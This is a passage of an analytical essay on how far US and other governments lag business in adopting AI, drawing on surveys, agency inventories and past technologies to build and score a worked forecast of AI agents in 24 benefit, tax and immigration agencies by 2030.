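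Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, combined this framework with DiMaggio and Powell's theory. They extracted 18 challenges from 43 studies and revised the list to 13 after 21 experts commented on it. The challenges include poor data, weak governance, low AI literacy and high costs. They also noted which institutional pressures affect each challenge.

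The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but it cannot show which barriers will last. It links normative pressure to all 13 challenges and coercive pressure to 11, so these labels barely distinguish the challenges. It also does not rank the challenges or estimate their size. Nikiforova and colleagues note that many of them, such as poor data and limited infrastructure, are not specific to the public sector. A forecaster should correct for such a problem only if it is worse in government than in business, because the business adoption curve already includes the delays it caused companies.

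### Can barriers explain any result?

Critics can object that a list of barriers and accelerators fits every outcome, because late adoption can be attributed to slow procurement and early adoption to an order. The same procurement rules, pay scales and lack of competition existed in the 1990s, when American government was ahead of business in desktop computers and internet use at work.

The cloud case shows how easily a forecast can be made to fit a known result. The 2011 strategy estimated that 25% of IT spending could move to the cloud. Agencies had not considered two-thirds of their investments for the move, which leaves about 8%. If they moved a quarter of that by 2014, the result is 2%, the share GAO found. But nobody could have made this forecast in 2011, because the two-thirds figure comes from the same audit as the result and the quarter was chosen only to produce the right answer.

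The objection holds for unquantified lists, but not for a barrier whose size and conditions the forecaster states in advance. "No agency will buy a new AI claims system within 18 months of its release unless it already has the money" can be proved wrong, whereas "Procurement will slow AI" fits almost any result. The forecaster should also specify which layer of adoption each barrier affects. Most of these barriers affect formal purchases and the redesign of work, and few stop a caseworker from opening ChatGPT. The forecaster should therefore expect a larger gap between government and business in process integration than in individual use. If surveys found the opposite, the list would have failed this test.

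The best evidence would come from changes to one barrier at a time. FedRAMP's new routes provide such a test for AI services that obtain certificates in late 2026. If security approval was the main obstacle, agencies should begin using these services widely during 2027, especially those from small suppliers that could not afford the old process. If annual budgets matter more, agencies will have to include the services in the budget round that starts in spring 2027, and spending on them should rise little before October 2028. No increase at either time would point to old systems, staff shortages or a lack of demand. FedRAMP would first have to collect data on how much agencies use the services.

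## Government AI adoption to the end of 2026, tested against the analogy

If institutional barriers mainly hold back formal purchases and the redesign of work, government should trail business only slightly in individual use of AI, and further in organisational adoption and process integration. Surveys and agency records up to late 2026 provide a partial test of this, and are also relevant to the dispute over whether government will fall further behind as AI improves.

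### The argument that the gap will grow

In 2025, *The AI Adoption Gap*, an article from the research group Forethought, argued that the US federal government was falling further behind the private sector on AI. It warned that delay could weaken oversight of AI companies and force the government to adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, with little time for safeguards.

The evidence comes from job listings, surveys and contracts. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector listings but stayed at about 0.25% of public ones, so the private share went from about twice the public share to about eight times. This is good evidence of a growing gap in expertise, but job listings are a poor measure of use, because caseworkers can use ChatGPT even if their agency employs no AI engineers.

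The survey evidence is weaker because it compares adoption by organisations with use by individuals. In late 2024, Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, surveyed 839 people who make IT decisions in the public sector, and 12% reported that their organisation had adopted generative AI. The article contrasts this with a national survey in which 28% of respondents used generative AI for work. A closer comparison is Oliver Giesecke's survey, which found that a quarter of civil servants used generative AI for work, according to the Hoover Institution. This reduces the gap with the national figure from 16 percentage points to about 3.

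Federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts by August 2023. The Department of Defense accounted for 82% of this, although its share of federal IT spending has historically been below half. These figures show uneven adoption within government but include no comparison with firms. Contract values also understate adoption through very cheap deals, such as those that gave agencies a year of ChatGPT or Claude for one dollar.

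The article's prediction that the gap will widen rests partly on arithmetic. If AI improves faster than linearly, a government that stays a fixed number of years behind will fall further behind in capability. In the invented figures below, business always uses the newest AI and government uses AI from two years earlier.

| How AI capability grows | Year 4: business, government | Gap | Year 8: business, government | Gap |
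|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 4 points a year | 16, 8 | 8 | 32, 24 | 8 |
| With the square of time | 16, 4 | 12 | 64, 36 | 28 |
| Doubling every year | 16, 4 | 12 | 256, 64 | 192 |

If government stays two years behind, the gap remains at 8 points with steady improvement but grows from 12 points to 192 by year 8 with annual doubling. Under annual doubling, cutting the lag to one year would still leave a gap of 128 points in year 8. To keep the gap at 12 points, government would have to be less than four weeks behind by then.

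The gap in points can grow without government's disadvantage growing. With annual doubling, business has AI four times as capable as government's in both years. If capability grows with the square of time, the ratio falls from four to less than two. Which measure matters depends on the work. A benefits agency whose AI is good enough to read a claim form loses little if insurers have something better. But a regulator looking for flaws in a company's newest model, or an agency defending its network against attackers with the newest tools, is competing with someone better equipped.

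The arithmetic also assumes that late adopters get old technology. That is realistic where suppliers keep a separate, older version for government or where an agency spends years building a system around one model, but not where an agency subscribes to an ordinary chatbot.

The article gives three ways the gap might not widen: AI progress could stall, adoption could become a top national priority, or government could take more direct control of AI development. Progress did not stall in 2025 or 2026. Adoption became a higher priority, and Brookings describes a series of orders and plans in which the White House pressed agencies to move faster.

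### The argument that diffusion is slow everywhere

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat progress in AI models, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy as separate processes. Because the speed of that spread depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, they expect AI to take decades to transform work in both business and government. They cite electricity as one precedent, since factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings and work around them.

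This view undermines the table above, which assumes that users get the full benefit of whatever AI they have. If firms can use only a little of what the newest models can do, a large gain in capability will widen the gap between firms and agencies only a little. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly businesses can reorganise.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. This faster spread seems to count against slow diffusion, but they reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each.

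The same contrast appears within government. About 32% of American public administration employees used the internet at work in December 1998, roughly five years after the first popular web browser appeared. By comparison, 43% of public employees used AI at work three years after ChatGPT's release. But these AI users already had computers and internet connections, which employees in the 1990s had to wait for their employers to buy.

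Data on how often people use AI support Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. AI has spread very quickly as something people try or use occasionally, but far fewer use it every day. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks by March 2026. Of those users, 70% (about 39% of all workers) had used it in the past week, and 24% (about 13% of all workers) had used it every day that week.

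### Why surveys of public employees disagree

Esnaashari and colleagues found in two surveys, about sixteen months apart, that the share of UK public sector workers using generative AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 55% in March 2025. Use also grew outside office jobs. In 2023, 11% of social care workers and 12% of emergency service workers used it. In 2025, the figures were 49% in social welfare and housing and 53% in public safety, although these cover all ten countries in the later survey, not just the UK.

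The rise is large enough to be real, but the exact levels are doubtful. All 3,362 respondents in 2025 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nearly two-thirds were under 40, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match the public workforce. The EU sample had only 568 people from seven countries, who answered in English. The figures for use also include people who had tried AI and stopped. Across all countries, 74% had used some kind of AI at work, but only 63% were current users.

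Age also distorts the comparison between countries. In the EU sample, 41% of respondents were under 30, compared with 12% in the UK sample, and younger workers use generative AI more. The survey's average usage rates by age group suggest that age could explain up to about 5 points of the EU's 10-point lead over the UK in use.

The figure is much lower in American training records. InnovateUS, a non-profit that has trained more than 250,000 public employees, surveys people before their courses. Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu introduced its report in Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* in October 2026. According to Blake's *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (2026), the report found that 51% of respondents had never used generative AI before their first course. Another 14% had used it privately but never at work. The total of 65% matches the "nearly two-thirds"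 without workplace experience in McCue's *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (2026), published by Porumbescu's university.

About 35% of the InnovateUS trainees had therefore used generative AI at work, half the 70% that Esnaashari and colleagues found among American respondents. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. People who use AI every day have less reason to take an introductory course, while people who earn money on a survey website are likely to be comfortable with new software. The trainees were also unevenly spread, with more than a third in Washington DC, Indiana and Ohio.

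Timing also affects the comparison, because InnovateUS collected its 106,300 responses between June 2024 and May 2026, while use was growing quickly. Gallup, which recruits its panel by random sampling, found that AI use among American public employees rose from 28% in the second quarter of 2024 to 43% in the last quarter of 2025. If use grew steadily and InnovateUS collected its responses evenly, the average over its two years would be about 38% on Gallup's measure. That is close to 35%, although Gallup asked about all kinds of AI. For American government, 70% in early 2025 therefore looks much too high.

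ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports another high figure. In a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, over 70% used AI, but only 18% thought governments were using it effectively.

The InnovateUS survey is more useful for the reasons people gave for not using AI. Among those who did not use it at all, 28% thought it did not apply to their job, 23% did not know how to use it and 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to. An employer could teach people how to use AI through training and make clear what is allowed through a policy. Those who thought AI did not apply to their job may have misunderstood what it can do, or they may be right, for instance if they repair roads.

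### The same question in both sectors

Measuring a lag between the sectors requires asking both the same question. Gallup does this in the US, counting people who use AI at work at least a few times a year. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) provides the public-sector figures below, and *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* (WCBM) provides the earlier private-sector ones.

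| Date | Public employees | Private employees |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2023 | 17% | – |
| Early 2024 | – | 26% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 28% | – |
| Early 2025 | – | 37% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 43% | 41% |

AI use among public employees reached 28% within months of reaching 26% among private employees, and by the end of 2025 public employees were two points ahead. The private sector led in frequent use (at least several times a week), by 25% to 21%. Frequent use in the public sector was 10% in 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. At its pace of growth since then, it would take about eleven months to reach 25%.

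Part of government's strong showing comes from its mix of jobs, as Makridis points out. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 66% of Americans who could do their jobs remotely used AI in late 2025, compared with 32% of everyone else. If the share of jobs that can be done remotely is at least six percentage points higher in government than in the private sector, the mix of jobs explains government's entire lead in AI use. After adjusting for that mix, government's four-point lag in frequent use would grow to between five and six points.

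As with computer use in 2003, the comparison depends on the industry. Total use was 77% in technology, 64% in finance and 33% in retail. Government, manufacturing and healthcare were all between 41% and 43%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that government follows the private sector after several years. Private use was 26% in early 2024, so even a two-year lag implied public use of about 26% at the end of 2025, but it was 43%. The three-year lag that the official in the invented example assumed for the benefits agency would have been even less accurate, although the official was forecasting a new claims service, not individual use.

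Government's own trend was a better guide. Public use rose by 11 points in the year to the second quarter of 2024, and extending that rise in a straight line gives 44.5% for the end of 2025. But assuming the same percentage growth, 65% a year, gives 59%. Forecasting from the trend therefore also requires a judgement about the shape of the curve, which two early observations are not enough to determine.

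Mixing surveys can easily create a false lag. The Census Bureau's figure of 55% for March 2026 is 12 points above Gallup's figure for public employees a few months earlier. But the Census survey covered workers in general and did not report on government employees separately, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026), and it prompted people with a list of tasks. Gallup's figure for all workers had reached 52% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), but it does not separate the sectors either.

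### Workers ahead of their employers

Government employers have moved more slowly than their staff. In the EU, individual use of AI stands at 65% and organisational adoption at 19%. The gap is wider in some professions, such as education, where 86% of EU respondents used some kind of AI and 22% reported that their organisation had adopted it. Esnaashari and colleagues explain the gap by noting that workers can open a consumer chatbot in a browser, avoiding the procurement process that slows their employers down.

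Employees in government and business are adopting the same consumer products at the same time, so individual use in government does not really follow individual use in business. An analogy with business works well here, with a lag close to zero, but for a reason that does not apply to anything an agency has to buy, approve or build.

Workers who are asked whether their organisation has adopted AI do not always know. In Gallup's survey of all American employees in late 2025, 38% said it had, 41% said it had not, and 21% did not know. Many public employees may likewise be unaware of a system that another department uses. This could explain some of the 46-point gap in the EU, though hardly all of it.

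The sectors differ most clearly in management. In late 2025, 37% of American public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% of private-sector employees. That 16-point gap is much larger than either gap in individual use, as one would expect from the list of institutional barriers. However, having a strategy is an imperfect measure of adoption, because an agency can publish one without buying any AI tools, and a small firm can buy a tool without one.

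Support from managers seems to matter in both sectors. In public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with strong support from their manager used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with weak support. The private figures were 80% and 44%. Support may not be the cause, since managers may encourage AI where it is already useful. But private employees were ahead whether support was strong or weak, so weaker support from public managers cannot fully explain the public sector's lag in frequent use.

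Counts of organisations can even make government look years ahead of business. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Using the same survey, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the share among firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7% by October 2026. All 13 large federal agencies, each with more than 15,000 employees, had reported at least one use of AI by 2023, but an organisation of that size is likely to have some AI somewhere.

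Formal adoption does not guarantee use either. The General Services Administration (GSA) gave its staff an in-house chatbot, but about 65% of employees never opened it during the period studied, according to GSA's usage records. A forecaster who counted licences or accounts would have missed the low use. In the accompanying survey, the drawback staff chose most often, at 52%, was that the chatbot did not fit into their existing workflows.

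Adoption led by workers also causes problems. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker without AI training used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. According to Reboot Democracy, the worker entered confidential family details and did not notice that its text understated signs of danger. Written rules do little good if staff have not heard of them, and only 8% of British respondents knew of the government's generative AI framework more than a year after its publication. An agency that discovers a case like the one in Victoria may ban consumer tools, so individual use could fall even while business use keeps rising.

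Staff in some offices have gone further and changed how they work without buying anything. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two internal control offices in Brazil's Federal District where staff took a 20-hour course and then used free versions of commercial chatbots. They loaded the relevant rules into customised assistants, and a person reviewed every draft. Average processing time fell by 18% at one office and 50% at the other.

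This is weak evidence that the chatbots caused the improvement, because Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both offices, and the comparison is only with the year before. But the case shows that process integration can begin without a procurement. Starting this way is more plausible for a small office that produces documents than for a benefits agency, whose claims system connects to tax and payment records.

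### What the inventories show about process integration

Since 2020, a presidential order has required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings. The total rose by about 1,400 from 2023 to 2024 and 1,500 from 2024 to 2025, so growth was fast but did not accelerate much. Some of the increase came from clearer instructions about what to report.

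Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. Contractors took part in about half of the projects still under development but in 72% of those in full operation. Agencies may be building up their own skills for newer projects, or they may be able to make prototypes but not to scale them without outside help. The inventories do not show which explanation is correct.

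Adoption is concentrated in a few large agencies. Five account for more than half of all reported uses, while the 11 small agencies that took part listed only 60 between them. The Social Security Administration, the closest American counterpart to the official's benefits agency, reported about 33 uses, 17 of which supported services to the public and benefits processing. AI is therefore close to the core of its work, but the count does not measure how many claims would stall if the AI failed, which is the test of process integration.

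Auditors found government adoption at a similarly early stage in the UK. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). It found that 37% were using AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning uses. In the US, GAO reported in 2025 that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year, while their AI uses overall had nearly doubled. The nearly ninefold rise in generative AI uses is partly due to the small starting number.

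The inventories leave out most of what a forecaster needs. An assistant for 100,000 employees and an image classifier for five scientists each count as one entry. The inventories do not record how often people use a tool, whether it saves money or what happens to an employee's work without it. They also omit caseworkers who use ChatGPT on their own initiative and AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

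Even the fate of pilots is hard to track. Some entries have no permanent identifier, so the Brookings researchers had to match them by agency and name. They matched just over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 total. The other half may have ended, changed name or become part of a larger project. Forecasters therefore have no reliable figure for the share of pilots that survive, although past pilots are the natural reference class for a new pilot.

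Safety information is also incomplete. More than 85% of the uses that were operating in 2025 and formed the main basis of important decisions lacked some of the required details about testing, monitoring or appeals. If officials start to enforce the requirement, agencies may have to do extra work or withdraw some systems.

Agencies report only what they can disclose, so the inventories contain little about defence, where government has spent most. According to Wall Street Journal reports cited by Brookings, the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. If the reports are correct, the military used a commercial model in some of the most dangerous work a government does. They do not establish that planners depended on it, but they make it hard to defend a single adoption lag for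 a government that includes both the military and agencies that list five uses of AI.

Business has no matching inventory, so nobody can calculate the lag in process integration from these lists. The survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues suggested that firms are also at an early stage. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited by Blake, 80% of private-sector respondents thought AI had improved their personal productivity, but only 37% reported a positive effect on their organisation's earnings. The process-integration part of the prediction therefore remains untested.

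### Is the lag widening?

The gap in frequent AI use between public employees and the workforce as a whole has probably grown since 2023. In the second quarter of that year, 10% of public employees used AI frequently, compared with 13% of Americans in remote-capable jobs and 8% of other workers. The figure for all workers was therefore between 8% and 13%, so public employees were at most 3 points behind. By the end of 2025, 26% of all workers and 21% of public employees used AI frequently, a gap of 5 points. Differences this small could partly reflect sampling error.

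The gap in percentage points can also widen while the lag in years stays the same. On the invented business curve with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, a government exactly one year behind trails by 5 points in year 2, 11 points in year 7 and 4 points in year 12. The gap is widest in the steep middle of the curve, and frequent use of AI may now be heading there. Gallup's published figures are too sparse to show whether the lag in years has changed for frequent use.

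The evidence that the gap is widening is stronger for expertise. The gap in AI job listings grew until 2023, and the federal government then tried to close it, posting 318 technical jobs that required AI skills in 2024. Between the start of 2025 and the Brookings report of April 2026, it posted only 160 full-time jobs requiring those skills. At least a quarter of all its AI listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation, and easier to dismiss, when the administration cut the workforce in early 2025. A new two-year programme, the US Tech Force, may replace some of them. Staff can keep using chatbots without these specialists, but agencies will find it harder to rebuild services or judge what suppliers sell them.

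Frequent AI use is growing faster in technology firms, the most advanced adopters, than in government, even though government keeps up with the average firm in the share of people who use AI at all. In the last quarter of 2025, frequent use in technology firms rose from 50% to 57%, while total use barely changed. Public employees took two and a half years to gain 11 points. *The AI Adoption Gap* is concerned with government's ability to oversee the companies that build AI, so technology firms are the relevant comparison.

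## A worked forecast: AI agents in government casework by 2030

Nobody has measured how far government trails business in redesigning work around AI, so any forecast of that lag has to combine several weak kinds of evidence. This illustrative forecast concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. A forecaster with better data should replace the guesses used here.

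### A question that can be settled

This forecast is for the share of large American benefit, tax and immigration agencies that will have an AI agent handling part of their live cases at the end of 2030. The result depends on which agencies are included. This list has 24: the IRS, the Social Security Administration, the Veterans Benefits Administration, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and the unemployment insurance and tax agencies of the ten most populous states. Each counts equally, so one agency adds about four percentage points to the share.

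An agency passes if, in the last three months of 2030, an agent performs at least two successive steps on 5% or more of new cases in one main line of work, without an employee starting each step. An employee may still make the decision. The 5% threshold excludes small pilots.

The IRS is piloting a tool that could meet the forecast's criteria. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), the agency wants the tool to review a taxpayer's response, summarise it, build a case and give the case to an employee to decide. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a British model that identifies benefit claims for review. A similar American model would not meet the criteria, because it would only choose cases for staff to handle.

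The forecaster should also decide in advance what evidence will settle the question. Case logs showing which steps an agent took are better evidence than measures of how well it worked. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable. An agency that has published no evidence by mid-2031 and does not answer a written request counts as a fail.

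### The starting point in late 2026

Insurance claims handling is the closest business equivalent to government casework, but the evidence comes mostly from individual firms and vendors. According to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026), the insurer Hippo has launched an AI workflow designed to let its current staff handle 30–35% more claims, but that figure is a goal rather than a measured result. O'Hanlon's *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots* (2026) reports that the head of the software firm Cytora said its deployment at Zurich showed that agents were past the experimental stage, but he sells the product. In October, Visavadia's *Insurance needs to tap into agentic AI to evolve* (2026) still reported advice that insurers should begin using agents in claims, which suggests that many had not.

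None of this gives the share of insurers that would pass the test. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that AI adoption of all kinds among America's largest listed companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. As a guess, I assume that about a fifth of large insurers would pass at the end of 2026 and half at the end of 2028.

Government is at an early stage too. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes states running unemployment claims through AI, and the Department of Veterans Affairs already uses claims-processing technology. These reports do not show what share of cases an agent handles. The forecast assumes that one of the 24 agencies passes now and none did a year ago.

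### Five past technologies

The forecast needs a curve for the insurers. A simple one puts the share of eventual adopters at 1 / (1 + 9^(−y/3)), where y is the number of years since half of them had adopted. (This is the Bass model with no independent adoption and q = 0.73.)

| Years from the halfway point | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eventual adopters | 10% | 19% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 81% | 90% |

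If insurers reach the halfway point at the end of 2028, they will be two years past it at the end of 2030. Agencies that lag them by three years will be one year short of it, at 32% of the ceiling. Multiplying that share by the ceiling gives the forecast.

| Past technology | Lag | Ceiling | Share of agencies, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use at work | 0 years | 100% | 81% |
| Electronic tax payments | 0 years | 94% | 76% |
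| Cloud computing, first service | 3 years | 100% | 32% |
| Electronic tax filing | 5 years | 95% | 10% |
| Shared service centres (UK) | 15 years | 80% | 0% |

Only the lags for the internet and shared services compare government with business. The lag for cloud computing is the time security approval used to take, and the lag for tax filing is the delay against Congress's target. Tax payments get a lag of zero because of the legal mandate. The ceilings are also rough, since some measure dollars, returns or employees instead of agencies. The 100% ceiling for the internet is based on the assumption that every large agency eventually put staff online.

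The median is 32%. Leaving out the highest and lowest results gives a first range of 10% to 76%. This range is too wide to plan a budget on, but it reflects the uncertainty better than assuming a single lag of three years.

### Correcting for barriers

The past lags already include ordinary procurement delays and budget rounds, so correcting for them would count them twice. A correction should cover only what has changed since then or what makes agents different from the earlier technology. The size of each correction here is a judgement.

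| Correction, applied in turn | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 32% | 76% |
| Faster security approval: one year off the cloud lag | 10% | 50% | 76% |
| Links to old case systems: one year added for the internet, payments and cloud | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| Staff cuts and rising caseloads: one year off every lag | 18% | 50% | 76% |
| Agencies that refuse or give up: ceilings cut by a tenth | 16% | 45% | 69% |

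The security correction reflects FedRAMP's faster reviews. The next correction lowers the predicted speed of adoption, because staff could use a web browser or a first cloud service alongside the old systems, while an agent has to read and update case files.

Staff cuts give agencies a reason to adopt AI quickly. The IRS lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its chief now wants an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). Caseloads may also grow as AI makes it easier to write claims and appeals. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases of this in 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

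Some agencies may still refuse to use agents or abandon them after errors. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that a member of Congress said some veterans' benefits staff had reported incorrect information from their claims technology.

The forecast includes no correction for keeping decisions with people, because the question allows it and insurers want much the same arrangement. Davis (2026) reports in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* that claims leaders prefer AI to automate tasks rather than decisions.

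Together the corrections raise the median from 32% to 45%. The guess about when insurers reach halfway matters just as much. If they get there a year earlier than assumed, the corrected median rises to 61%, and if they get there a year later, it falls to 29%. A proper survey of insurers would therefore improve the forecast more than further argument about procurement.

Counting the agencies that pass today would also help. With the corrected lags, the internet case implies that about four of the 24 should already pass, the cloud case about one, and the tax filing case none.

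### Other ways to answer the question

A forecast based on government's own trend needs no evidence from insurers. If the number of agencies that pass rises from none to one in 2026 and by one a year after that, five will pass in 2030, or 21%. If it rises to one in 2026 and doubles every year after that, 16 will pass, or 67%. The midpoint is 44%, but the record is too short to show which path is right.

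Extending the current trend has done well against human forecasters. A 2022 tournament on global risks collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individuals did not beat this method on the first 38 questions to be settled. The group's median was much more accurate than individuals, but it did not beat the trend either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which favours trends, and the use of AI agents may change faster.

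No forecasting panel covered here has asked about agents in these 24 agencies. The nearest question is on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where 48 people have predicted what share of American workers will use AI daily in 2030. The median in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on 5 December 2026 was 52%, with a 50% chance that the share will fall between 38% and 65%. Daily use was 15% in May 2026, according to Metaculus.

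A forecaster can use the panel's pace of growth, but cannot treat 52% of workers as 52% of agencies. The panel expects slower growth than the curve used for insurers, which would take a technology from 15% to 77% in four years. Using the panel's pace in the analogy leaves the corrected median at 45% and narrows the range from 16–69% to 25–60%.

Panels have been better at predicting what AI can do than how much people will pay for it. Median forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue that year by a factor of about two, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. This is a reason to raise a panel's adoption forecast a little.

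The remaining method is to count projects and estimate each one's chance of passing by 2030. The numbers below are invented because federal inventories do not list casework agents separately and state projects would need their own count.

| Stage at the end of 2026 | Agencies | Chance of passing | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already passes | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Funded pilot | 7 | 70% | 4.9 |
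| Announced plan | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Nothing public | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Total | 24 | | 12.2 (51%) |

Plans are a good guide over short periods. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that American businesses predicted their AI use six months ahead to within 2 percentage points on average. Accuracy varied greatly between industries, and adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster. But over four years, agencies will cancel some pilots and start projects that nobody has yet announced. Some current projects, such as the IRS's agent, also have no announced deployment date.

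### When to combine the methods

The three estimates are 45% from analogy, 44% from the trend and 51% from the project count, an average of 47%. The central estimate is 50%, or 12 agencies, rounded up because forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. A reasonable 80% interval is 5 to 20 agencies, or 21% to 83%. It is wider than the corrected range from analogy because experts' ranges are usually too narrow and all three methods depend on guesses.

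Combining methods helps most when they go wrong for different reasons. The analogy fails if insurers are a poor guide to government, but that would not affect the trend. The trend and the project count, however, both depend on what agencies disclose. If agencies don't disclose their AI agents, both estimates will be too low, and averaging them will not correct the error. The close agreement between the methods is also weak evidence, since one person chose all the inputs.

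A forecaster should drop the average if Congress sets a legal deadline for using agents, and should rely more on the trend as yearly counts accumulate.

An AI system can supply another forecast to average with those from people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on a Metaculus leaderboard. An AI forecast could still improve the average if its errors differ from people's, but a system that draws on the same articles about insurers may make the same mistakes.

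### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

To use it here, the forecaster turns the central estimate and interval into three statements. Suppose 15 agencies pass.

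| Statement | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 agencies pass | 90% | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| At least 12 pass | 50% | 1 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| At least 21 pass | 10% | 0 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.09 |

A forecaster who expects a long lag might give the same statements probabilities of 60%, 20% and 2%. If 15 agencies passed, this forecaster would score 0.27, which is worse than the combined forecast. If only three passed, this forecaster would do better, scoring 0.13 against 0.36 for the combined forecast.

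The three statements depend on the same count, so they are closer to one test than to three. A forecaster should also record one probability based on analogy, one on the trend and one on the project count before combining them. Repeating this for many technologies would produce a scored record of analogies from business to government, which research on analogy lacks.

### Signs that should change the forecast

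The number of agencies that pass will be slow to show whether adoption is accelerating. By the end of 2028, it will be three if it grows by one a year and four if it doubles every year. The difference becomes clear only in 2029, when the totals would be four and eight. Before then, deployment dates, multi-year contracts and surveys of insurers are more informative. If a survey showed insurers reaching halfway a year early, the estimate from analogy would rise by 16 points and the three-method average by about 5.

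Weaker human oversight would also speed up adoption. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If benefit agencies took the same view, they could deploy agents sooner, but a serious error could make them withdraw the agents just as quickly.

A security breach could delay adoption. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled a hack of the benefits system (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). The report should affect a British forecast immediately. It should affect an American forecast less, unless American agencies respond by restricting what software can connect to case files.

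Agencies might use AI agents to keep up with more claims, but Schmitz and colleagues point out that fees and similar obstacles are the quickest response to a flood of claims. If agencies chose those instead, the correction for rising caseloads would be too large.

The United Arab Emirates will provide an extreme case. It aims to move half of government operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years and has enlisted 17 partners, Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap*. Success would show that agents can do such work on a large scale, but it would be much weaker evidence of how quickly American agencies can change their rules and replace old systems.

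### When the technology keeps changing

AI products can change what they do as they spread, unlike hybrid corn, which improved over the years but remained seed corn. A curve of insurers' chatbot use up to 2026 describes software that mostly answered questions, but agencies in 2030 will be choosing among systems that can work through a case.

AI can improve faster than experts expect. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on the time a human expert would need. When a survey of experts opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Benefit claims differ from software tasks, but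 a forecast based on the agents of early 2026 would already have been out of date.

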